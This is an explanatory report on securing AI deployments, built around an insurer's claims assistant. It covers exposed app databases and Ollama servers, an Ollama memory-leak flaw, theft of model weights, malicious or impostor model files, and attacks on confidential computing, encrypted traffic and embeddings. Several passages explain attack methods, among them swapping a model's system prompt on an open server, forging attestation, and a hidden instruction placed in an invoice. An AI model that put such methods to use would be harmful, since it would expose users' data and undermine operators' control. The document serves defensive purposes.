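| Study | What researchers checked | Open without a login | Open and apparently sensitive | Sensitive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Access, May 2026 | Public apps and other assets | 380,000 | About 5,000 | 1.3% of those open |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains | 16,326 | 9,104 | 3% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects | 24,664 | 7,403 | 21% |
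| Claroc, November 2026 | 37,571 live Grok apps | 35,578 | 650 to 800 | About 2% |

Crissy Field's share is much higher partly because a single email address was enough to count, even a shop's public contact address. The other three shares are between 1% and 3%, but they also measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck. Scanners also tend to avoid some of the most sensitive apps. Escape's *Methodology*, which describes an earlier scan of AI-built apps, excluded sites recognisably about health or education because researchers usually have no permission to probe them.

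### What is specific to AI?

None of these mistakes requires AI. In October 2026 CitySourced, which makes software for local government, turned out to have left a database open to anyone with a browser. *Massive GovTech breach leaks 42 million documents* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this exposed thousands of documents full of personal information. Tools for building apps without code have exposed data too. One of them, Adalo, sent complete user records regardless of what an app was supposed to display, so the apps' makers could not have protected their users. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, puts the number of affected apps at more than a million.

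Lovable's own API also had a flaw, separate from the errors in its users' databases. In April 2026 the flaw gave outsiders access to chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects, according to the OECD incident monitor entry *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026). Customers could not have prevented this with row-level rules in their apps. Lovable denied that there had been a data breach.

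AI services add a new kind of record, the chat log. People type whatever is on their mind into a chat box, whereas a web form collects only what its designer asked for. A customer asking the insurer's assistant about a vet bill might mention a divorce or a lost job, and employees paste in contracts and spreadsheets. A leaked chat log can therefore reveal far more about a person than a leaked customer list.

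Chat logs are also harder to recognise as sensitive, because a column called "message" could hold anything, unlike one called "passport_number". UpGuard sorted databases mainly by such names, so it may well have missed conversations full of personal details. An owner who inventories personal data by reading column names would make the same mistake.

AI app builders also let people who aren't developers publish software. Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that his mother builds apps with Lovable and is unlikely to think about role-based access. Professional developers can forget a database rule too, but they know that such rules exist. Outside review may not catch these mistakes. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* reports that Apple's reviewers look mainly for malware and breaches of its development rules, and apparently don't check the servers behind an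 app.

It is less clear that AI writes worse access rules than people do. Loupia (2026) reports in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard blames apps built by AI coding agents. But UpGuard's sample included any site with signs of Supabase, so its totals don't separate AI-built apps from hand-written ones. Crissy Field and Claroc each looked only at apps from one AI builder, with no conventional apps for comparison. There is better evidence that the volume of new apps contributes to the problem. Even if AI made no more mistakes per app than a human developer, hundreds of new apps a day from a single builder would still mean many more open databases.

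Some checks need no knowledge of code. The claims handler could open the page in a private browser window, then log in with an account that should have no access. That would catch a public sharing setting and the faulty Google login, but it could miss a database that sends more than the screen shows. To help find such databases, Supabase has a tool that lists open tables, and Lovable runs a quick scan for missing rules whenever a user publishes. Lovable's more thorough scan runs only if the user starts it. It is fairly easy to find a missing rule with an automated scan, but harder to determine whether the owner meant everyone to be able to read a table.

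Safer defaults also protect people who never run a check. On 30 May 2026, Supabase began closing new tables in new projects to its public data interface by default, and on 30 October it extended this to new tables in existing projects. Existing tables keep their old permissions, so an open table in an app from 2025 will stay open until the app's owner, who may have forgotten about it, changes the settings or takes the app down.

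## How are models and the servers that run them left unprotected?

Inference servers, the programs that load AI models and answer requests to them, can be as open to strangers as the databases behind an app. Ollama, one of the most popular, is free software for running language models on one's own computer. It has no login, which is reasonable on a laptop because Ollama normally accepts requests only from programs on the same machine.

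SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains that changing one setting opens Ollama to other computers. Suppose a developer at the insurer tries out a model for the claims assistant on an office PC, and a colleague wants to use it from another computer. The developer changes the address on which Ollama listens from 127.0.0.1 (this computer only) to 0.0.0.0 (every network the computer is on). The office firewall still blocks outsiders. Later, the developer needs a faster graphics processor, so they rent a machine from a cloud provider and copy the setup to it. The new machine has a public internet address, and unless a firewall protects it too, anyone who finds that address can use the model.

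Ollama users have asked for a login since October 2023, and several have written the code for one. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, by LeakIX, a company that scans the internet for open systems, recounts how Ollama's maintainers turned these offers down. The maintainers want Ollama to remain a plain model server and advise owners to put a proxy in front of it, a separate program that checks a password before passing a request on. LeakIX calls this negligence. It found 12,269 open servers, a count that can't show how many owners follow the advice because it leaves out servers behind a working proxy, though LeakIX takes it as proof that nobody does.

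LeakIX's comparison with older software is more persuasive. The databases Redis and MongoDB also used to accept connections from anywhere without a password. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and MongoDB later changed its defaults. Redis has refused outside connections since 2016 unless the owner explicitly allows them. Ollama could do the same without managing user accounts.

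### What a stranger can do with an open server

The simplest way to abuse an exposed model server is to use its hardware, for instance to write spam, while the owner pays for the electricity or the cloud rental. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* mentions a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, in which attackers targeted exposed model servers, according to the security firm Pillar Security.

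A stranger can also change what the server runs. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article from April 2026, reports that Ollama accepts commands to delete a model, download a different one or create one with a new system prompt, all without a password. A test on a private server confirmed the deletion. If the claims assistant depended on an open server, a stranger could swap its model for one whose system prompt had no refund limit, and the insurer might not notice until someone looked at the payments. Ollama can also upload models to other servers, so the stranger could copy the weights the insurer had fine-tuned on its claims.

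The risk to connected tools is harder to judge. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys and found that 48% of open Ollama hosts advertised tool calling. It rates tool access without a login as the most severe risk it found. But the label means only that the model can write a request such as "look up policy 4417", which a separate program has to carry out. When a stranger queries the model directly, the request comes back to the stranger and never reaches the insurer's policy database. The share of hosts with tools attached is therefore presumably smaller than 48%. Swapping the model would be more dangerous, because the insurer's own software would then act on the new model's requests.

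### How many servers are open?

Published counts of open Ollama servers differ by a factor of more than 200. In September 2025, Cisco reported 1,139, found through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Eight months later, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory from the data security company Cyera, put the number at about 300,000.

| Source | Published | What the figure covers | Servers |
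|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | September 2025 | Matches in Shodan's existing index | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | January 2026 | Every host seen at least once in 293 days, across 130 countries | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers then answering without credentials | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Matches in Shodan's existing index | Over 25,000 |
| Cyera | May 2026 | Internet-facing servers, no counting method given | About 300,000 |

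The 175,108 hosts are a running total, and 36% of them appeared only once. Many were on home internet connections, where providers sometimes change customers' addresses, so one computer may have counted as several hosts. SentinelLABS and Censys recorded 7.23 million sightings, or about 24,700 a day. If they saw each open host about once a day, which would fit their other figures, about 25,000 servers were open at any one time.

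That is close to the Shodan result from April 2026, which *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* presents as a 22-fold rise since Cisco's search. The author accepts that Shodan has become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase. It may explain most of it, because SentinelLABS and Censys were already finding far more servers when Cisco published its count of 1,139. The two Shodan searches also seem to have differed, although the author describes them as the same. Cisco looked for the word "Ollama" on the program's usual port, while the April search used Shodan's own product label. The number of open servers may well have grown, but these counts aren't enough to establish that. The author plans to repeat the April search every quarter, which would be a better way to measure growth.

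Cyera's 300,000 is the least certain figure, and it has spread quickly. Two days after the advisory, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) gave the number as "more than" 300,000 instead of "approximately" 300,000. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports only one open Ollama server, because its scan covered mostly routers and gateways, which rarely run language models.

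Most of the open servers were doing little. When Cisco sent a simple test question to each of the 1,139 servers, only 214 had a model that answered. In April 2026, between 8% and 12% of a sample of 254 European hosts had a model loaded in memory at any given moment. It is also unclear who owns the servers, because a student's project and an insurer's claims assistant look much alike from outside. LeakIX writes that the owners are not hobbyists on home networks, but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of its total, and SentinelLABS found 56% of hosts on the networks of telecom and home internet providers.

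### A fix that few owners heard about

An open server also exposes its owner to every flaw in the software. In 2026 one such flaw, now called CVE-2026-7482, let strangers read parts of Ollama's memory. A malformed model file could make the program read past the end of the file's data and into whatever lay next to it. According to Cyera, that could include users' conversations, system prompts and the keys to other systems. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, from a security vendor, gives the fullest timeline:

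- **2 February:** Dor Attias, a researcher at Cyera, reports the flaw to Ollama.
- **25 February:** Ollama fixes it in version 0.17.1, but the release notes don't mention a security problem.
- **26 February:** Attias warns Ollama that owners won't know they need to update.
- **2 March:** Attias asks MITRE, the organisation that runs the public CVE catalogue of software flaws, for a number. MITRE doesn't reply, and a reminder on 26 March also goes unanswered.
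- **Late April:** Attias turns to Echo, another body that can issue numbers, and Echo assigns one.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), gives 4 May as the publication date, though Indusface gives 1 May. By 4 May, the fix had been available for 68 days. Security scanners and update tools rely on CVE numbers to identify dangerously outdated programs, so they could not warn owners about this flaw during that time. Software makers sometimes keep quiet about a fix to avoid alerting attackers, but this works poorly for Ollama because its code is public and attackers can compare the old and new versions.

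Some owners had updated anyway, so not every open server was still vulnerable in May. Others update very late. LeakIX found that about 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it counted still had a serious flaw from 2024. Cyera states that Ollama listens on every network by default, but OSV's *CVE-2026-7482*, an entry in a database of open-source flaws, says that default installations accept only local requests. Cyera may have meant Ollama's ready-made container image, which does listen on every network.

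Neither Cyera nor Indusface describes a theft through the flaw. Indusface says an attack would leave no error in the logs, so the lack of known cases isn't very reassuring. Both advise owners whose servers were open before the update to replace any keys stored there. Requiring a login would have kept most strangers from reaching the flaw, though it would not have removed it.

### How quickly can someone steal the weights?

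Stealing a model is far cheaper than training one. RAND's (2024) study of securing model weights cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also avoids any monitoring or usage limits set by the developer. RAND cites reports that a model from Meta leaked in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, and it considers at least one of the two to have been among the best models at the time.

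The defender's main advantage is that model weights are large, so they take time to copy. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 19 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the insurer limits outgoing traffic from that machine to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 31 hours. The limit would hardly affect the claims assistant, because 10 megabits per second still carries more than a million characters of text every second.

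| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters at two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| A compressed version of the same model | 42 GB | 6 minutes | 9 hours |
| A small fine-tuning add-on | 0.5 GB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |

The compressed size comes from a copy of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, that LeakIX found on an open server. The last row matters most to an organisation like the insurer. Many companies fine-tune a public model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Anyone can download the original, so a thief needs only the adapter, and most people would not notice a theft that takes seven minutes.

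A limit that makes a theft take 31 hours helps only if somebody is watching. A thief who started on Friday evening would finish early on Sunday. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, and encrypting that disk wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the running server.

RAND's study defines five security levels by the attackers a developer's defences should be able to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of leading state hacking units, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports that RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and mapped 38 ways to get at model weights.

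Companies don't publish their levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, places them broadly at SL3. The Institute for Security and Technology says current best practice falls short of SL5. If these estimates are right, the leading labs can stop most criminals but not a determined state. Reaching SL5 will take time because it requires special buildings and hardware that a company has to plan years ahead.

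The levels matter less to the insurer. RAND leaves out models whose weights are already public, and it considers only theft, not tampering.

### Model files that can run code

Downloading a model can expose an organisation to malicious code. Hugging Face, the largest public hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Some are in a format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can call functions elsewhere on the computer, including ones that run system commands (Qin, Li and colleagues, *DITTO*, 2026). Opening a pickle file from an unknown source is therefore much like running a program from one, and the damage can happen before the model is used.

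Safer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF store the weights and a description of them in a fixed layout, with no code to run. The program that reads these files can still have bugs, however. The flaw in Ollama, for example, was in how it handled GGUF files.

Most new models no longer use pickle. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used it in 2023. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. But older models remain in use. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that 21% of popular models were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. Monthly downloads from repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Many of those repositories also offer a safer version, and the figures don't show which version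 people opened.

Protection depends on the hub that hosts the model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that Hugging Face scans for malware and dangerous pickle files, while PyTorch Hub documents no security measures at all. Hugging Face labelled 21 files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe", but the researchers classed all 21 as harmless. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models. Users who see that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the warnings. Scanners also miss some malicious files, for example when a model's packaging hides the pickle part from the scanner but not from the program that loads it.

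Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. The researchers already knew about the attacks in those 92 models, so the perfect score is weak evidence that DITTO would catch new ones. Refusing pickle files wherever a safer version exists is simpler than scanning them.

Known malicious models are rare, though nobody knows how many have gone undetected. The security company JFrog found 495 on public registries, according to a summary on daily.dev. That would be fewer than one in 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face alone.

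### Impostors and signatures

A model in a safe format can still be a tampered copy passed off as the original. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that it gave a false answer to one question, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". The model otherwise behaved almost normally, so an ordinary quality test would probably not have caught the change.

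*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry coalition CoSAI, describes how producers can sign model files so that users can detect tampering. The producer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, then signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The user checks who signed the list, recomputes the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. This check reveals altered files even if an attacker controls the hub that hosts them.

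Users have to know whose signature to expect, because an impostor can sign a model too. If they don't check who signed it, they would accept a valid signature from "EleuterAI", a misspelling of EleutherAI. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to check that the signature comes from a specific IBM email address.

Which files the signature covers also matters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other helper files that publishers often leave unsigned or change after signing. Signing the whole package and checking it when it is used would prevent the attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

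There seems to be no current figure for the share of public models that are signed. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue. OpenSSF reports that it has built its signing standard into that catalogue and into Google's Kaggle, and describes a Kaggle prototype that signs models automatically during upload. IBM still calls its signing feature experimental. Signatures offer protection only if someone checks them, and checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that operators still have to set up the check by hand when their servers download a model.

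A developer's signature covers only the original model file, so even a careful user may be unable to use it to check the file they run. Most people who run models on their own machines use compressed versions, often made by volunteers. In SentinelLABS's scans, 72% of the models were in 4-bit formats. A volunteer can sign the compressed file, but that signature doesn't show that the file was honestly made from the original.

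An outsider could verify a compressed model by repeating the compression and checking that the result is identical. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough information to do this. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for the compression program's settings, which can change the output. A legitimate copy made on a different computer may therefore look tampered with. They estimate that an attacker could hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights among such differences.

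The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories and matched only one using the published information. Once they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact compression used for each part of the model, they matched seven on ordinary PC processors. Publishers could record both details with almost no effort. Until they do, the insurer can download the signed original, check it and compress it itself.

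## What does encryption protect in an AI system, and what does it not?

A signature reveals changes to a model file, but only encryption can stop someone with a copy from reading it. A program that works with encrypted data needs the key or a service that decrypts the data for it. An attacker who takes over that program usually gets the data too, so the protection depends on who can use the key.

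### Data on a disk

The simplest way to protect data at rest is to encrypt the whole disk. The insurer's server gets the key when it starts and then decrypts any file a program reads. This protects the data if the disk is stolen, but an intruder who logs in to the running server can read everything the account they use is allowed to read.

The insurer can keep more people out by having the claims software encrypt each email before saving it. The database administrator then sees only scrambled text, and so does anyone who steals the database password. But the database can no longer search the emails, and the assistant still needs a way to decrypt them.

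Organisations with a lot of data usually use envelope encryption, in which a master key encrypts the keys that encrypt the data. Suppose the insurer keeps its ten years of claims emails in 120 monthly files:

1. The software creates a random data key for each file and encrypts the file with it.
2. A key management service encrypts the data key with a master key that never leaves the service.
3. The software stores the encrypted data key beside the file and erases the plain one.
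4. To read the file later, the software sends the encrypted data key to the service. The service checks whether this account may use the master key, records the request and returns the plain data key.

To replace the master key, the insurer only has to re-encrypt 120 short keys, less than four kilobytes in total. It can also destroy the master key when it retires the assistant, which makes every copy of the files unreadable, including backups that everyone has forgotten. (An intruder or a careless administrator who destroys the key has the same effect.)

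Most of the protection comes from the check in step 4. If the key service lets the live assistant decrypt only the current month, someone who steals the assistant's credentials gets one file instead of 120. If every account may decrypt everything, the extra layer of keys adds little protection, and none against someone who copies a backup that also contains a password for the service.

### Data on the network

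Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol behind "https" addresses. The customer's browser and the insurer's server agree on a new key for each connection, and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Neither the customer's internet provider nor other people on the café's Wi-Fi can read the messages.

But TLS protects only one connection at a time. A claims email passes through the customer's mail provider and then the insurer's, and both can read it. On the insurer's side, TLS often ends at a machine that distributes incoming requests. If the messages continue to the inference server unencrypted, an intruder on the internal network can read them. If the insurer rents its model from an outside company, that company's server decrypts every prompt.

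### Would encryption have prevented the leaks?

Encrypting stored data would have made little difference to most of the exposures at AI services. DeepSeek's open database and the servers behind the 302.ai and Lovable leaks responded to requests from anyone, so they would have decrypted the data before sending it.

| What happens at the insurer | Would encryption help? |
|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk | Yes, if the key is somewhere else |
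| A contractor copies a backup | Yes, if the contractor can't use the key |
| Someone records traffic between the office and the cloud | Yes, TLS hides the contents |
| A stranger queries an open database | No, the database decrypts the records before it replies |
| An attacker steals the assistant's credentials | Only for data that the assistant may not decrypt |
| An invoice contains a hidden instruction | No, the assistant receives the instruction in readable form |

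Public storage buckets are a partial exception. Amazon's storage service refuses anonymous requests for files encrypted through its key management service, because an anonymous visitor has no permission to use the key. On Azure, the storage account has that permission, so a public file stays readable even if the customer manages the key. The access check on the key protects the files on Amazon, since the encryption is equally strong in both cases.

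IBM found that 53% of breached organisations had not fully encrypted their sensitive data. This doesn't show that encryption would have prevented those breaches. Encryption would have helped where disks or backups were stolen, but the figures don't include how many breaches were of that kind.

### Encryption in use

A model normally can't compute on encrypted text, so the server has to decrypt it first. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that on an ordinary rented server, the prompts, replies and model weights are then readable to whoever controls the machine. That could be the cloud provider's administrator or an intruder with the same powers.

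Cloud providers divide each physical machine into virtual machines, which a program called the hypervisor manages. Confidential computing is meant to keep the hypervisor, and anyone who controls it, from reading the data inside a virtual machine. With Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and decrypts data only inside the chip. Nvidia's recent GPUs (the graphics processors that run most large models) extend this protection to work done on the GPU and encrypt the data that travels to and from it.

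The insurer can't see any of this from its own office. It relies on attestation, cryptographic proof from the hardware of which software is running on a machine:

1. As the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement.
2. A computer at the insurer sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the random number. The signing key comes with certificates that lead back to Intel or AMD. The GPU adds a report that leads back to Nvidia.
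4. The insurer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the one it expects for its own software.
5. If everything matches, the insurer's key service releases the keys to the weights and the customer data.

*C8s* (2026) describes a system for running groups of machines with encrypted memory. The cloud provider never holds the decryption keys, which the system keeps in encrypted memory and releases only to programs that have passed attestation.

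*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. An inference server with a flaw like the one in Ollama would therefore pass attestation and still leak its memory to strangers.

The insurer must also be sure that its connection ends at the machine that sent the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None prevented an attack in which the client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes that the hardware attest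 the key material for the current connection, and that the client send sensitive data only after checking that attestation. This still depends on the hardware being trustworthy.

### How much does confidential computing slow a model down?

Published slowdowns range from about 1% to 40%, and much of the difference comes from software settings. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same machine, with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, changing only whether the protection was on. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput, while those running standard software lost 30% to 40%.

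Encryption barely slows the GPU's calculations. The delay comes from sending instructions to the GPU through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that sent 181 instructions for every step of text generation, and encryption made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions into one package, each step took only 4% longer. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

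Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they published the high ones too. Independent results for Nvidia's older H100 are somewhat worse. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8%, which shrank as the model handled more text at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 11.5% to 20.2% when many requests arrived together. An insurer could offset a loss of that size by renting some extra capacity.

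### Attacks on the protected hardware

Hardware security is a bigger concern. To encrypt the large memories of cloud servers, Intel and AMD left out some protections. Researchers have exploited this with interposers, which are small, cheap circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module.

In *TEE.fail*, first disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used an interposer to record memory traffic on a fully updated machine. The encryption is deterministic, meaning the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. This let them build a dictionary of scrambled values and work out a secret Intel key while the processor was signing with it. With the stolen key, they could forge reports for machines that had no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia report from another computer as their own. At the insurer, the check in step 4 would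 succeed, and the attacker would receive the keys in step 5.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited a different omission. The processor can't check whether encrypted data in memory is the latest version. Their interposer makes the memory module discard chosen updates, so the processor keeps using old data that they prepared. On Intel's TDX, they used this to replace the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a trusted one. A stronger TDX setting would keep them from tampering with other customers' machines but not from forging the attestation report.

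| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of parts | What the device does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under $50 | Redirects memory addresses on older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic on current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Discards updates on DDR5 memory |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from TechRadar's *Battering down the doors*. Battering RAM's method doesn't work on DDR5, so DDRop drops updates instead, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

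All three attacks require physical access to the server, which the chipmakers don't promise to protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope and that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) also considers physical attacks out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

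As *AMD SEV-SNP* explains, customers need not trust the company that runs the hypervisor, but they must trust the company that houses the hardware, and in the cloud these are usually the same company. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, names data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes to a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues add tampering during delivery.

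Some attacks don't require physical access to the machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) used only software to change how data travels inside AMD machines, which let them read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that an attacker who can run code in outdated firmware on AMD's first SEV-SNP processors can extract the secret behind their attestation keys, so a report from such a chip that its firmware is current proves little. Chipmakers can dismiss these attacks less easily than physical ones, because confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from a hostile hypervisor.

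One response is to check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine also vouch for it. This would stop an outsider from passing off a server they had tampered with as part of a reputable cloud, but it assumes that no attacker has physical access to the organisation's own machines.

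Confidential computing still makes attacks harder. A cloud administrator who could once read the insurer's prompts remotely would now need to exploit a flaw in the chip or get a few minutes of physical access to the server. The insurer still has to trust the cloud provider, but has less reason to worry about it than before.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption removes the need to trust the hardware because the server never decrypts anything. In a toy example, a customer wants a server to add two vet bills, £40 and £50, without revealing them. The customer adds a secret number to each bill, 1,000 to the first and 2,000 to the second, and sends 1,040 and 2,050. The server returns the sum, 3,090, and the customer subtracts 3,000 to get £90.

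This trick handles only addition. Real homomorphic schemes also allow multiplication, and with both operations a server can approximate the calculations in a language model. If the insurer rented a model this way, it would hold the only key, so the model's owner couldn't read the emails or the replies. The owner would keep the weights on its own server.

The drawback is speed. Encrypted data can go through only a limited number of multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a slow step called bootstrapping. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) took just under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate each token with Llama-3-8B. Without encryption, a GPU generates dozens of tokens per second with this fairly small model. At the encrypted rate, a 200-token reply to a customer would take more than five hours.

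Processing the customer's message takes time too. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the same model took 94.5 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Smaller models are closer to being practical. BERT-Base, an older model that can sort text into categories, took 4.94 seconds on eight H100s. On a single A100, an older GPU, it took 24.6 seconds, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier program.

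Choosing the next token is also difficult. The model gives every possible token a score, and finding the highest requires many comparisons, which are slow under this kind of encryption. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) explains that the chosen token stays encrypted too, so the server can't look it up to continue the sentence.

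Homomorphic encryption wouldn't guarantee correct answers even if it were fast. Yu and colleagues assume that the server's operator follows the procedure and only tries to learn what they can. A dishonest operator could run a different model, and the insurer would need some other way to notice. The model's owner also couldn't check the encrypted prompts for misuse.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

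An eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted message can still see how long it is and when it was sent. TLS usually adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so the encrypted size reveals the original size. Chatbots often stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so an eavesdropper sees a long series of sizes and delays that depends on what the model is writing.

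In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the sizes and timing of encrypted replies reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models, mixing in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering questions from the size and timing data, and tested the classifiers on phrasings they had not seen.

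McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 of the 28 models, an eavesdropper could find at least 20% of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only about one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. Among a million conversations, that would mean finding about 20 of the 100 on money laundering.

The claim of no false alarms is weaker than it sounds. The published percentages fit a test with roughly 2,340 unrelated questions, far fewer than 10,000. A single false alarm in a test that size would have cut the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic) from 100% to about 4%. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively, and they tested only one topic. Still, the classifiers clearly learned something, and an eavesdropper could collect far more training data than the researchers did.

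Three defences were tested on GPT-4o mini, which proved hard to protect. The scores combine how many target conversations the classifier finds with how often it is right, and a perfect score is 100%.

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random-length padding to each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing still leaks |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
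| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These small improvements matter when the topic is rare, because even a few extra false alarms can outnumber the real finds. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk for now. Groups of five tokens worked much better for most other models than for GPT-4o mini.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Other providers declined or never replied. An easier solution for the insurer is to have its assistant answer by email. The assistant then sends the whole reply at once, so an eavesdropper learns little more than its length. A live chat on the insurer's website would need one of the other defences.

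### Recovering text from embeddings

The insurer's retrieval store probably contains embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The software compares them to find passages relevant to a customer's question. The numbers look meaningless to a person, so a company might treat them as anonymous and store them with less care than the original text.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that stolen embeddings can often be turned back into the original text. Their program guesses the text, then repeatedly computes the guess's embedding, compares it with the stolen one and corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages word for word, but was much less successful with longer passages. The attacker also needs access to the model that produced the embeddings, but many companies use models that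 anyone can query.

In tests, adding a little random noise to the embeddings made the original text much harder to recover while barely affecting search. An attacker who knows about the noise might adapt, so it is safer to give embeddings the same access rules and encryption as the text.

### Recovering training data from a model

A model's answers can reveal some of its training data. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) demonstrated this attack, called model inversion, on a face recognition model that output a confidence score for each name. They started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it to raise one person's score, which produced a recognisable face. Rounding the scores made the attack much less effective.

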